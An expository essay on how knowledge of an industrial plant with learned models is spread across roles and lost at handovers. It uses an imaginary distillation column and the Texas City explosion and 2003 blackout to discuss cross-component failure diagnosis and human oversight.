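An engineer who refits the column's estimator can explain what changed in the formula, but may not know why last year's thermometer readings were too high or how the optimiser uses the estimate. Other people know these things, or once did. People build up knowledge of a plant over decades, in different jobs and at different times, and some of it can be lost at every handover.

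### From process design to retirement

The table follows the imaginary column from its design to its removal, with one example of what can go missing at each stage.

| Stage | Who knows what | What passes it on | What often gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process design | The process engineer knows why one point of valve opening adds 2 °C | Design calculations, process diagrams | The conditions under which the 2 °C holds |
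| Instrumentation | The instrument engineer knows how accurate the thermometer is and why it sits on its tray | Data sheet, calibration certificate | Why the engineer rejected other trays |
| Control engineering | The control engineer knows how strongly the controller reacts, and why | Control description, loop test | The reason for a cautious setting, such as sparing the valve |
| Data preparation | The data engineer knows which records went into the dataset | Dataset description, cleaning program | That the thermometer read 3 °C high that year |
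| Model training | The data scientist knows that the line rests on readings from 118 to 122 °C | Model description, test on unused records | The range, once the line is in service |
| Integration | The automation engineer knows which programs use which signals | Interface specification, test cases | That the controller, estimator and optimiser share one thermometer |
| Commissioning | The start-up team knows how the real column differs from the design | Acceptance test, list of unfinished work | Temporary settings that nobody removed |
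| Operation | Operators know how the column behaves in cold weather | Shift log, handover talk | Why an operator changed the setpoint |
| Maintenance | The technician knows when the thermometer was wrong, and by how much | Work order, calibration record | A warning to whoever looks after the estimator |
| Retraining | The data scientist knows how the new line differs from the old one | Version record, comparison of both versions | Which signs of a fault now look different on the screen |
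| Retirement | The automation engineer knows which other programs still need the column's data | Shutdown checklist, data archive | What the archived signals meant |

Every stage produces a document, but often not for the person who most needs it. A calibration record shows the next technician that the thermometer is now accurate. The data scientist needs that information more, because the estimator's line was fitted to the old readings, but has no reason to look at calibration records. Schieseck, Topalis and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Formal Model for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* that replacing or calibrating a sensor can harm an AI application even when the new data is better.

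They also point out that model cards, the short standard documents that describe learned models, don't describe the plant. A card for the column's estimator could give its accuracy and training range without mentioning which thermometer the estimator reads. Schieseck and colleagues propose a machine-readable description that links the AI software to the plant's equipment, and have tried it on one industrial example. With this link, a technician could look up what depends on the thermometer before adjusting it.

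Hoffmann and colleagues at ABB give an organisational reason for these losses. Different organisations may be responsible for different phases of a device's life, and each keeps its data in its own format. Company mergers add more formats. People then copy information between systems by hand, which takes time and introduces errors.

The parts also age at different rates. Hoffmann and colleagues expect industrial sensor systems to last 5 to 30 years and consumer ones 2 to 5. Electrical switchgear lasts about 40 years, and learned models need periodic retraining. The column's steel vessel could therefore outlast several thermometers, dozens of versions of the estimator and the careers of the people who designed it. The ABB researchers say that there has been little research on coordinating these life cycles, and that people often forget to plan for the end of a system's life.

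Their remedy includes new jobs, such as an owner for the chain of programs that delivers the data, though they concede that these roles will be ill-defined at first. The account draws on ABB's own projects and gives no figures for how often knowledge goes missing. The researchers deliberately leave out safety because they think its requirements are much the same as in other industrial systems. However, the Research Council Industrie 4.0, a German advisory body, lists machine learning in its 2024 *Engineering Roadmap* as a technology that currently makes safety analysis harder.

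### A process with named roles and approvals

One response is to write down who does what at each stage. Rauh, Süner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)*, divide the life of an industrial AI application into four phases (ideation, development, operation and retirement) and eleven stages, each with named roles and defined inputs and outputs. Someone other than the people doing the work must approve the project before full development, before the first release and before each later update. The team also keeps "AI Cards" that describe the use case, dataset, model and deployment, and revises them as things change.

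AIM4M adds four roles to the usual ones in software projects. A hardware engineer connects the sensors and machines, and an infrastructure engineer provides the computers. A service engineer monitors the AI in operation and helps find the causes of odd behaviour. A quality inspector checks the model's results against product specifications and safety thresholds. At the column, an operator who saw a strange impurity estimate would naturally call the service engineer.

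The evidence for AIM4M is thin so far. Rauh and colleagues screened 275 publications, kept 11 and scored the process models in them against seven criteria of their own, with results from 21 to 64 per cent. They then designed AIM4M to meet the same criteria and reported that it met all seven. This shows that the design is consistent with its aims, but not that a factory using it loses less knowledge. The researchers say field studies are still needed.

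The approvals may also leave a gap, because they apply to changes in the AI application and the technician only recalibrated the thermometer. AIM4M includes continuous monitoring, which might detect the resulting error in the estimates. But by then the column could have wasted steam for weeks, which a phone call from the technician would have prevented.

### What people who build these systems report

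Interview studies better show what goes wrong in practice, although most cover software companies. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations, four of them outside the technology and consulting industries. The most common complaints concerned training data. The team that builds a model is usually not the team that collects and understands the data, and written descriptions of the data were almost never good enough. People kept the missing details in their heads. One participant worked with data that had up to 10,000 variables per row, which other teams added without much care. Another wanted to spend a week or two with one person who understood the data, because otherwise "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it".

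Responsibility for the finished product was also unclear. Several model teams said their job ended when they delivered an accurate model, while several product teams had no plan for testing the whole system with the model in it. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their systems performed in use. At the column, this would mean that one person had tested the estimator and another the optimiser, but nobody had tested the two together with a thermometer that reads 3 °C too high.

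Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, looked for wrong assumptions that one group made about another's work. In 20 interviews they found 140 such mismatches and traced them to 232 pieces of information that somebody had not passed on.

| Subject of the missing information | Share |
|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% |
| The computers and conditions the model runs in | 16% |
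| The model's task and purpose | 15% |
| Raw data | 10% |
| The software engineers' development environment | 9% |
| Data the model receives in use | 8% |
| Training data | 6% |

Test cases and specifications were the most common gaps for the trained model. More than half of the gaps for the conditions it runs in concerned logs and other records of what happened in use. One data scientist described being asked to investigate a bad prediction without the input data that had produced it. If the column's estimate was wrong one night, a data scientist would need that night's readings to investigate the error.

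A follow-up survey with 31 responses suggests why the gaps arise. Data scientists gave their highest rating for what to share about a trained model to measures of its accuracy, while software engineers gave theirs to test cases, the model's assumptions and limits, and help with interpreting its output. Experts who write down what they would want to know can easily leave out what the next person needs.

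Lewis and colleagues counted only problems that better communication would have solved, so their figures don't show what share of all failures came from poor communication. Grace Lewis also co-wrote both studies, which come largely from Carnegie Mellon University. Neither study includes much from the people who run the systems. Nahar and colleagues interviewed two people in operations, and when Lewis and colleagues asked interviewees to name an operations person on their team, most couldn't.

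In a newer study set closer to an industrial plant, *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at one semiconductor company, including a process engineer and a physicist. They identified 16 problems, most commonly unclear roles. One participant said that documents often failed to explain why somebody had prepared the data in a certain way or chosen a certain model. Another struggled with a database that recorded types of measurement as numbers, with no explanation of what they meant.

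The process engineer described a handover that people expected to take 100 hours of integration work, but it took about two after the departments spoke directly. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that some of these problems can be fixed quickly once the departments involved talk.

### Suppliers and people who leave

Talking to an expert is harder when they work for another company. One manufacturer studied by Nahar and colleagues used a learned model for quality control in production. Four data scientists at an outside firm built and ran the model, and the manufacturer's own team received only a connection through which its software could request results. The researchers describe the relationship as distant and formal.

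Suppose the column's estimator came from a supplier as a sealed program. An engineer could enter readings of 118, 120 and 122 °C, get back 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 per cent, and work out the formula. These tests wouldn't reveal whether the supplier had any records above 122 °C, or whether the thermometer was accurate in the year the records came from. With a 20-input network, the engineer couldn't even recover the formula this way, because there are far too many combinations of inputs to try.

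A supplier could disclose most of what the plant needs without giving away its design. The plant needs a list of the inputs, the range of the training data, some test cases with the expected answers, and notice of every update, none of which includes the fitted weights. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend published interface descriptions because customers fear becoming dependent on one supplier's proprietary technology.

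In-house models are also vulnerable, because the staff who understand them can leave. Participants at one organisation told Nahar and colleagues that it had lost knowledge, and even a model, when people left, because documentation was poor. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (2026) reports a survey of teams in the European Rover Challenge, a robotics competition. None of the teams found it easy to pass on knowledge, although 92.9 per cent used documentation to do so. The reasons for design decisions were often missing, so newcomers had to reverse-engineer earlier work. Competition teams probably change members faster than a refinery changes staff, but a refinery has to preserve its knowledge for much longer.

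*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) proposes a scoring scheme in which a well-documented outside model can eventually score higher than a poorly documented in-house one as local knowledge fades. The scores are illustrative and don't measure real plants, but the comparison is a useful warning against assuming that staff understand a model because it was built in-house.

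### Relying on what other people know

An operator who accepts the estimator's figure relies on evidence that someone else has. In 1985 the American philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence. Later work on dispersed knowledge, such as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), still draws on the idea. Suppose the data scientist has good evidence that the estimator works between 118 and 122 °C. The operator has never seen this evidence and might not be able to judge it. Hardwig argued that the operator can still be justified in believing the conclusion if there is good reason to think the data scientist has good evidence. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

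Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. He saw two ways to describe such a case. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

Justified reliance can still lead to a wrong answer. The operator relies on the data scientist, who relies on the data engineer, who relies on the thermometer's records. If the thermometer read 3 °C too high that year but reads correctly now, the impurity estimate is wrong even though all three may have had good reasons for what they believed.

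Relying on an expert also requires finding the right one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jäger's definition, under which someone is an authority for you if you correctly believe that they know more than you about a given subject at a given time, and if they are able and willing to help. The technician who recalibrated the thermometer is an authority on its readings but not on the estimator. The retired engineer who designed the column may know more about it than anyone, but can't help an operator who is unable to reach them at night.

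In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term "transactive memory" for how groups keep track of who knows what. In a 1995 experiment, Liang, Moreland and Argote taught students to assemble radios, either with their future group or separately. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. These groups had only three students each, and keeping track should, if anything, be harder in a plant whose experts work for several companies and may never meet. Four of the 12 people whom Azamnouri and colleagues interviewed mentioned limited awareness of each other's skills, and one thought the biggest problem was that colleagues "do not know what I know".

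### Whether a team can understand what no member does

In the earlier example of the recalibrated thermometer, the technician knows that it read 3 °C too high until last spring. The data scientist knows that all the estimator's training records date from before then. The control engineer knows that the optimiser lowers the setpoint until the estimated impurity reaches 1.2 per cent.

Together, these facts explain why the column uses too much steam. The line fitted to the old readings gives 1.3 per cent impurity at 120 °C instead of the correct 1.0, so it reaches the 1.2 per cent limit at 121 °C. The optimiser stops there, although the product would still meet the limit at 118 °C. None of the three could work this out alone. Logicians call a conclusion distributed knowledge if it follows from what the members of a group know between them, even if no member has drawn it.

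So a team can understand something that none of its members understands alone, at least in the sense that together they have everything needed to reach the answer. Each of these three people may be puzzled by the column's steam consumption, but together they may be able to explain it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) makes the related point that a computing system is opaque only relative to a particular agent.

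Once the three specialists have talked, they can explain the fault in a few sentences that the operator can also follow. This weakens the argument that one operator cannot understand the system. Nobody has all the specialist knowledge in the plant, but acting on this fault requires only three facts, each from a different specialism, and the difficulty is knowing which three people to ask.

Finding the right experts takes preparation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends testing a handover instead of just delivering the records. In the test, the people taking over have to find and combine the relevant expertise, explain what the system covers and say which questions remain open. At the column, an engineer could show the new team an estimate of 1.3 per cent beside a laboratory result of 1.0 per cent and ask whom they would call about the difference.

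The team also needs to write down its assumptions wherever one person's work feeds into another's. For the thermometer and the estimator, a useful note would be: "Fitted to readings from 118 to 122 °C. Tell the estimator's owner before recalibrating or replacing this thermometer." The second sentence matters most because the technician would read it just as the assumption is about to fail.

Putting such notes in a shared folder is not enough. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a team whose members needed a common store of information but did not always check it for updates. The store did not highlight changes and often did not preserve the discussion behind a decision. Two people at the semiconductor company also complained that colleagues ignored existing documents. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the whole system and make sure the technician sees the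 note and the data scientist hears about the recalibration.

Even a well-organised team can't combine facts that none of its members know. If the technician adjusted the thermometer without recording it and then left, the remaining staff would have to reconstruct what happened from laboratory samples and old readings.

### The systems engineer

One candidate for this responsibility is the systems engineer, whose job is to make the parts of a complex system work together. On this view, one person can understand enough, because they need to know what each part does for the others but not how it works inside. *Model-Driven Engineering Method to Support the Formalization of Machine Learning using SysML* (Raedler, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) lists what a systems engineer should specify for a data scientist: the system's parts, how they may interact, what data they exchange, how the data is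 related and what the analysis is for. For the imaginary column, that specification would fit on a page or two.

Only one of the 12 participants in the semiconductor study raised the problem that nobody "holds all the strings together", even though the individual contributors were often highly skilled. Another participant thought clear responsibilities were the answer, because understanding a colleague's work in depth takes too much time.

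In *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Wu (2024) examined the V-model, a standard systems engineering method. Engineers divide the system into subsystems and components, with written requirements and interfaces at each level, then test the components, the subsystems and finally the whole. Wu interviewed 11 people at nine software companies and concluded that the method suits many of the problems they reported, including uncertainty about who tests the complete system. Some interviewees had investigated faults but could not tell whether the learned model or something else had caused them.

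The support is weaker than it sounds because Wu recruited the participants through professional contacts and sent them a list of known problems before the interviews, which may have encouraged them to agree. The method is also slow, because a change in the model means updating all the related documents. A team that refits its estimator every month might stop updating them, leaving the systems engineer to work from outdated information.

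According to the Research Council Industrie 4.0, each engineering discipline has its own way of modelling a system, and questions about the whole system require combining these models into one valid picture. How to combine them is still a research question. A systems engineer can have a correct description of every part and still be unable to predict what the parts will do together.

The systems engineer also knows only the connections that somebody has identified. A diagram of the column may show that the controller, the estimator and the optimiser share a thermometer, but not that a colder condenser at the top changes the temperature at the bottom. When the impurity rises, the systems engineer can see from the diagram which components to check and whom to call, but still has to find out which component is at fault.

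## Diagnosing a failure that crosses component boundaries

When the column's impurity rises, all but one of its components may be working exactly as their designers intended.

For example, suppose the thermometer from earlier reads 3 °C too high while the optimiser is switched off. The screen again shows 120 °C and 1.0 per cent impurity, but the column is at 117 °C and the product contains 1.3 per cent.

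The operator now switches the optimiser on. The estimate is 0.2 percentage points below the limit of 1.2, so the optimiser lowers the setpoint to save steam. It stops at 118 °C, where the estimate reaches the limit. The column is then at 115 °C, and the product contains 1.5 per cent impurity, assuming the estimator's straight line still holds at that temperature.

The thermometer's bias caused 0.3 of the extra 0.5 points of impurity, and the optimiser's move caused the other 0.2. The move would have been harmless with an accurate thermometer, because a true 118 °C gives exactly 1.2 per cent impurity.

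Specialists who each check their own component will find nothing wrong. The control engineer sees a reading that matches the setpoint. The mechanic finds the valve at 37.5 per cent, where the controller set it. The data scientist puts 118 into the estimator's formula and gets 1.2. Even a check on the estimator's training range passes, because the reading of 118 °C is within the 118 to 122 °C that its records cover. The column's actual temperature is outside that range, but the program receives only the reading.

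### A repair that hides the fault

The laboratory then reports 1.5 per cent impurity while the screen shows 1.2. The quickest remedy is to add 0.3 to every estimate. The estimator now shows 1.5 at a reading of 118 °C, so the optimiser raises the setpoint until the estimate returns to 1.2, at a reading of 121 °C. The column's actual temperature rises to 118 °C, and the next laboratory sample matches the screen.

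| Stage | Reading | True temperature | Valve opening | Estimated impurity | True impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate thermometer | 120 °C | 120 °C | 40% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Thermometer reads 3 °C high | 120 °C | 117 °C | 38.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Optimiser lowers the setpoint | 118 °C | 115 °C | 37.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Staff add 0.3 to the estimator | 121 °C | 118 °C | 39% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

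Quality has recovered, but the thermometer still reads 3 °C too high. If the steam supply fails, a low-temperature alarm set at 110 °C will sound only when the column has cooled to 107 °C. If the bias grows to 5 °C, the impurity will rise to 1.4 per cent, and staff may add another 0.2 to the estimator. When a technician fixes the thermometer, the correction to the estimator will become an error and waste steam.

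The good laboratory result after the repair doesn't prove that staff found the cause. Suppose the thermometer had been accurate, and deposits inside the column had added 0.3 points of impurity at every temperature. Adding 0.3 to the estimator would then have been the right repair. The optimiser would again have settled at a reading of 121 °C, and the laboratory would have found the same 1.2 per cent impurity.

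A second thermometer would have distinguished deposits from a bias in the first thermometer before anyone changed the estimator. With deposits, both thermometers would have read 118 °C. If the first thermometer was biased, the second would have read 115 °C, where the estimator's original line gives the 1.5 per cent that the laboratory found. Both the sample and the second thermometer are needed to identify the faulty instrument.

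### Perrow and Leveson on why such failures happen

The best-known general theory of these failures comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who began it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argued that two properties, which he called interactive complexity and tight coupling, together make a major accident almost inevitable in the long run.

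According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. It has tight coupling if its parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest.

The column has a little of both. An operator who switches on the optimiser to save steam doesn't expect to make a thermometer fault worse. The coupling is tight because the optimiser sends its setpoint straight to the controller. It would be looser if the product went into a holding tank until the laboratory had tested it. The tank would keep bad product from customers even if nobody knew about the thermometer fault.

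In complex systems, as Perrow defines them, no one operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. But an operator who can't foresee the effect of switching on the optimiser may still be able to work out afterwards what went wrong.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. In her theory, safety depends on constraints, such as keeping an impurity at or below 1.2 per cent, and an accident happens when the people and equipment responsible for a constraint don't enforce it. This can happen because a part breaks, or because the parts interact badly even though each one works.

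Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. The reactor had just received its catalyst, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

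No component failed, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leaving the controls alone is a sensible rule when a process is steady but a dangerous one when it is changing, so someone had to consider the rule and the chemistry together.

The column isn't such a pure case, because its thermometer is faulty. Following Leveson, it is still useful to ask what should have kept the impurity within its limit. The estimator and the optimiser were supposed to do that, but all their information came from the faulty thermometer.

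Perrow and Leveson disagree most about what to do. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) wrote that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are too dangerous to exist, because no effort can make them safe. One of his reasons is that extra safeguards add complexity. He argues in his earlier book that they may also create new kinds of accident.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this argument when the safeguard is backup equipment. Engineers had added zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety, but in 1966 a piece broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considers no other kind of safeguard. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or separate its parts. They can also prepare for accidents without predicting every cause, as shipbuilders do by providing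 lifeboats.

The lifeboat example is a good answer to the premise that intervention requires complete knowledge, because a lifeboat works whatever caused the leak. But it doesn't entirely refute Perrow. Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, and that owners often choose complex, tightly coupled designs because they are more efficient. Perrow's claim that accidents in such systems are inevitable is hard to test because it gives no rate, so a plant that runs for forty years without a disaster doesn't contradict it.

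Some organisations, including air traffic control, seem to run hazardous systems with very few accidents, and other researchers have reported that people there know almost everything technical about their work. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are simpler than they look. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and limits what passes between them, so a controller can correct a mistake before it spreads. If Dulac and colleagues are right, one way to make a system understandable to one person is to divide it so that person needs to know only one part and what passes between it and the others.

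### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. It began with a 52-metre distillation column that a crew was restarting after maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the crew pumped flammable liquid into the column for over three hours while none came out. The level instrument measured only part of the bottom 2.7 metres, and its reading fell as the column filled.

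| Time | Level on the screen, as a share of the instrument's range | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 48 m |

The instrument was calibrated for a liquid of the wrong density, probably because its data sheet was out of date. Several people had information that could have exposed the error or stopped the start-up.

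| Who | What they knew | When | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance supervisors | The level instrument needed repair | By 10 March | They decided there was too little time and put it off until after the start-up |
| Night lead operator | He had already filled the column and its pipework | About 3 a.m. | He left early, didn't record the completed steps, and the logbook entry was one vague line |
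| Managers at the morning meeting | The storage tanks seemed to be full, so the start-up should wait | Early morning | Nobody told the crew |
| Experienced day supervisor | How the unit behaved during a start-up | Until 10:47 a.m. | He left for a family emergency, and nobody with his experience replaced him |
| Day board operator, who ran the controls | Liquid was entering and the outlet valve was shut | From 9:51 a.m. | The two flows were on separate screens, and he trusted the level reading |

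The falling level reading was false, but it looked normal to the board operator because he thought the pipes and heat exchangers were still empty and would draw liquid out of the column as they filled. The night crew had already filled them, but the handover left this out. The person who briefed him had not done that work and gave few details.

A separate high-level alarm should have sounded during the night, but its mechanism had jammed, and its silence seemed to confirm the reading. The operators didn't know at what level it was supposed to sound, so nobody noticed the failure. The gauge glass on the side of the column could have shown them the actual level, but it had been too dirty to read for years.

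Subtracting outflow from inflow would have cast doubt on the level reading. At 10:10 a.m., liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, and the outflow meter showed 4,100, although little or nothing was leaving. Even by the meter's figure, the column and its pipework were gaining almost 16,000 barrels a day, which is hard to reconcile with a level reading that kept falling for three hours. The control system didn't do this subtraction, and neither had the one at Milford Haven eleven years earlier.

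The final minutes fit Perrow's idea of complexity. The crew, concerned about the lack of outflow, opened the outlet valve, and liquid began to leave at 12:59. Opening the valve was right, but the hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The column heated rapidly, and its contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14, even though the total amount inside was already falling. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack, and the vapour exploded six minutes later.

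The accident as a whole fits Perrow's theory less well, because he claims that some accidents will happen despite the best efforts to prevent them. The refinery had already had eight serious releases from the same stack, and high levels had occurred in most earlier start-ups. The board operator was running three units after 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts. The start-up procedure called for putting the outlet valve in automatic, which would have required no diagnosis. Operators had become used to departing from the procedure because it didn't cover problems they often met during start-ups.

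### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where three of the utility FirstEnergy's main transmission lines touched overgrown trees and shut off between 15:05 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

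FirstEnergy's operators didn't notice the problems on the grid because their alarm software had stalled shortly after 14:14 and nothing warned them that it had. They took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy, while people in at least six other places had evidence that it was not.

| Who | What they knew | When | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's computer staff | The alarm server and then its backup had failed | 14:41 and 14:54 | They restarted a server but neither told the operators nor checked with them that the alarms worked |
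| AEP, a neighbouring utility | A line the two companies shared had briefly shut off | It called at 14:32 and 15:19 | FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and saw no problem |
| MISO, the regional coordinator | Switches had opened on the first line to fail | 15:05 | Its software didn't connect the switches to the line, and staff realised only that evening |
| Perry nuclear plant | Its generator's voltage was unstable | It called three times from about 15:35 | FirstEnergy's operators thought the trouble was on someone else's system |
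| A tree-trimming crew | A tree had touched a line | Reported at 15:45 | The report named the wrong line, which was still carrying power |
| PJM, AEP's coordinator | Another FirstEnergy line seemed to be dangerously overloaded | It called at 15:56 | FirstEnergy couldn't confirm this and blamed AEP |

At 16:05:57 the overloaded line shut off, and the failure spread across the region.

MISO had a program, called a state estimator, that might have provided an early warning. It combines measurements with a mathematical model to calculate conditions across a grid, much as the column's estimator calculates impurity from temperature. At about 12:15 it produced a bad result because it still counted a disconnected line as working. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

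When staff restarted the automatic runs at about 14:40, the program failed again because of a second disconnected line. At 15:09 an engineer told the operator which line was probably responsible, but the operator wrongly replied that it was in service. The program was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the failure began to spread.

FirstEnergy's main computer was still collecting mostly accurate measurements and sending them to its neighbours. Its operators could have found the failed lines by searching through many screens if they had known to look. The investigators concluded that the most critical cause of delay was how rarely the operators shared clues with one another. Some worked across the hall from the others. The operators kept separate handwritten logs, had no large map of the grid on the wall, and had little training for emergencies.

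Sharing information might not have been enough. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power transfers to relieve an overloaded line. Neither knew that another main line had shut off three minutes earlier, and the investigators found the cut would have had little effect. Their modelling suggests that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the blackout, but FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely.

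NERC, the industry body responsible for the grid's reliability rules, published a separate report. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions of people and organisations and does not count the alarm failure or the trees as causes. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but an operator that day still needed to know about the alarms and the trees.

Neither accident involved a learned model, which supports the objection that cross-component failures were hard to diagnose long before industry used AI. The accidents also count against the premise that an operator needs all of a system's specialist knowledge to intervene. In both cases, the operators needed information they would have understood at once. The board operator at Texas City needed to know that the pipes were already full, and FirstEnergy's operators needed to know that their alarms had stopped.

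These failures were harder to diagnose than they look in hindsight, because a person can understand each fact and still not know which ones to look for. The Texas City investigators held 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents before they could say which facts mattered. In Ohio, a MISO program that tests what would happen if another line failed showed several hundred problems at around 15:00, and only some of them concerned FirstEnergy.

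### Incidents with learned models

No investigation comparable to these two appears to exist for an accident in which a learned model helped run a plant, even from 2025 and 2026. The closest case is a furnace fire described by Neve, in which an AI system misdiagnosed a sticking fuel valve as a faulty temperature sensor. Neve doesn't name the plant or give a date, so nobody can check who knew what, or whether staff had reason to doubt the advice.

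The lack of cases is weak evidence that learned models are safe. The plant at Yokkaichi is one of the few that let them control equipment directly, so there have been few chances for an accident. Official investigators also study explosions and deaths, not slightly impure product. The imaginary column could exceed its limit for a month without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

Investigators can also overlook a model's part in an accident. Leveson points out that the "root cause" depends on where an investigator stops looking. In 1995 an airliner crashed in Colombia after a pilot entered the wrong code for a radio beacon, and she found seven plausible explanations for the mistake, from haste to inconsistent charts. An investigator at the column could stop after finding that the thermometer read 3 °C too high, and never mention that an optimiser had added to the impurity.

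Without published cases, plants can't learn from one another's mistakes. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) was still referring to the Texas City explosion twenty years later. *Investigation Digest* (CSB, 2025) describes how the board's report on a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo listed the explosion among several publicly investigated incidents. Engineers who install learned models have no such collection to consult.

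### Can AI do the diagnosis?

If the evidence is spread among too many people, a program that reads all of it might find the cause. Gattu's company sells such a program, and it is the most direct reply to the argument that one operator can't understand the plant. The operator would only need to use a tool that could trace a symptom to the component responsible, without understanding every component.

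Some of the measured results are good. In the *OperAItor* tests, all three programs had a true fault among their top three in all 20 scenarios. But 20 scenarios are too few to show that a tool is dependable. A program that misses the true fault one time in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of missing none in 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The researchers also chose the faults. Texas City would probably be a harder test, because it had a false level reading, a jammed alarm, an unreadable gauge glass and a false flow reading all at once.

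A high score can also come from knowing which faults are common. Suppose the column's valve has settled at 38.5 per cent with the reading at 120 °C on 20 occasions. A biased thermometer was the cause 15 times, and a warmer feed the other five. A program that receives only those two signals can do no better than blame the thermometer every time. It would be right 75 per cent of the time without telling the two causes apart. The programs in *OperAItor* had far more measurements, but buyers should still ask how such a tool performs on the rarer faults.

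A more basic problem is that the tool may rely on the same faulty instruments as the operators. At Texas City, it would have received a falling level reading and no signal from the high-level alarm, both of which wrongly suggested that the column wasn't too full. A program that followed the majority of its level signals would have made the same mistake as the board operator. Subtracting the outflow from the inflow might have revealed the problem, but a program can do that with one line of ordinary code and no machine learning.

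The blackout shows the same weakness in diagnostic software in actual use. MISO's state estimator failed because it had outdated information about two lines. Another MISO monitoring tool assumed that the first FirstEnergy line to fail was still in service, so it didn't predict the next overload. At FirstEnergy, the backup server took over the alarm program, which was still stalled, and the server failed 13 minutes later. A second copy of a diagnostic tool offers little protection if it has the same inputs and software.

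AI diagnosis is therefore most useful when it uses evidence that the control system doesn't. For the column, that means laboratory results, the feed instruments, maintenance records and a second thermometer. A language model that reads shift logs could also have helped at Texas City, but only if the night operator had written down that the pipes were full.

The tool should also suggest a test for each suspected fault, because checking a diagnosis usually takes less knowledge than making one. If a program lists the thermometer, deposits in the column and a bad sample as possible causes, the operator can ask for a new sample and have a technician compare the thermometer with a recently calibrated one. If the calibrated thermometer reads 115 °C and the column's reads 118, the column's thermometer is wrong, and the operator doesn't need to know how the program arrived at its list. Until somebody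 makes that comparison, though, the column keeps producing material with 1.5 per cent impurity unless the operator acts without knowing the cause.

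## How people can intervene without understanding everything

An operator can often act without knowing the cause of a problem. The operator in the last example could switch off the optimiser and raise the setpoint from 118 to 122 °C before knowing whether the problem is the thermometer, deposits or a bad sample.

| Actual cause | True temperature | True impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 3 °C high | 119 °C | 1.1% |
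| Deposits add 0.3 points of impurity | 122 °C | 1.1% |
| Bad sample, nothing wrong with the column | 122 °C | 0.8% |

The product meets its 1.2 per cent limit in all three cases, so customers don't receive bad product, though somebody still has to find the fault. If the sample was bad, the column wastes steam until then, because the valve opens to 41 per cent instead of 39. The operator only has to know that a hotter column makes a purer product and how hot the column can safely run.

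### Four conditions for effective oversight

The argument against the single operator depends on what counts as "meaningful" intervention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a definition for people who supervise AI. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. Oversight is effective, in their view, if and only if the person meets four conditions:

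- **Causal power:** they can make a change that affects the risk.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone too exhausted to concentrate may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

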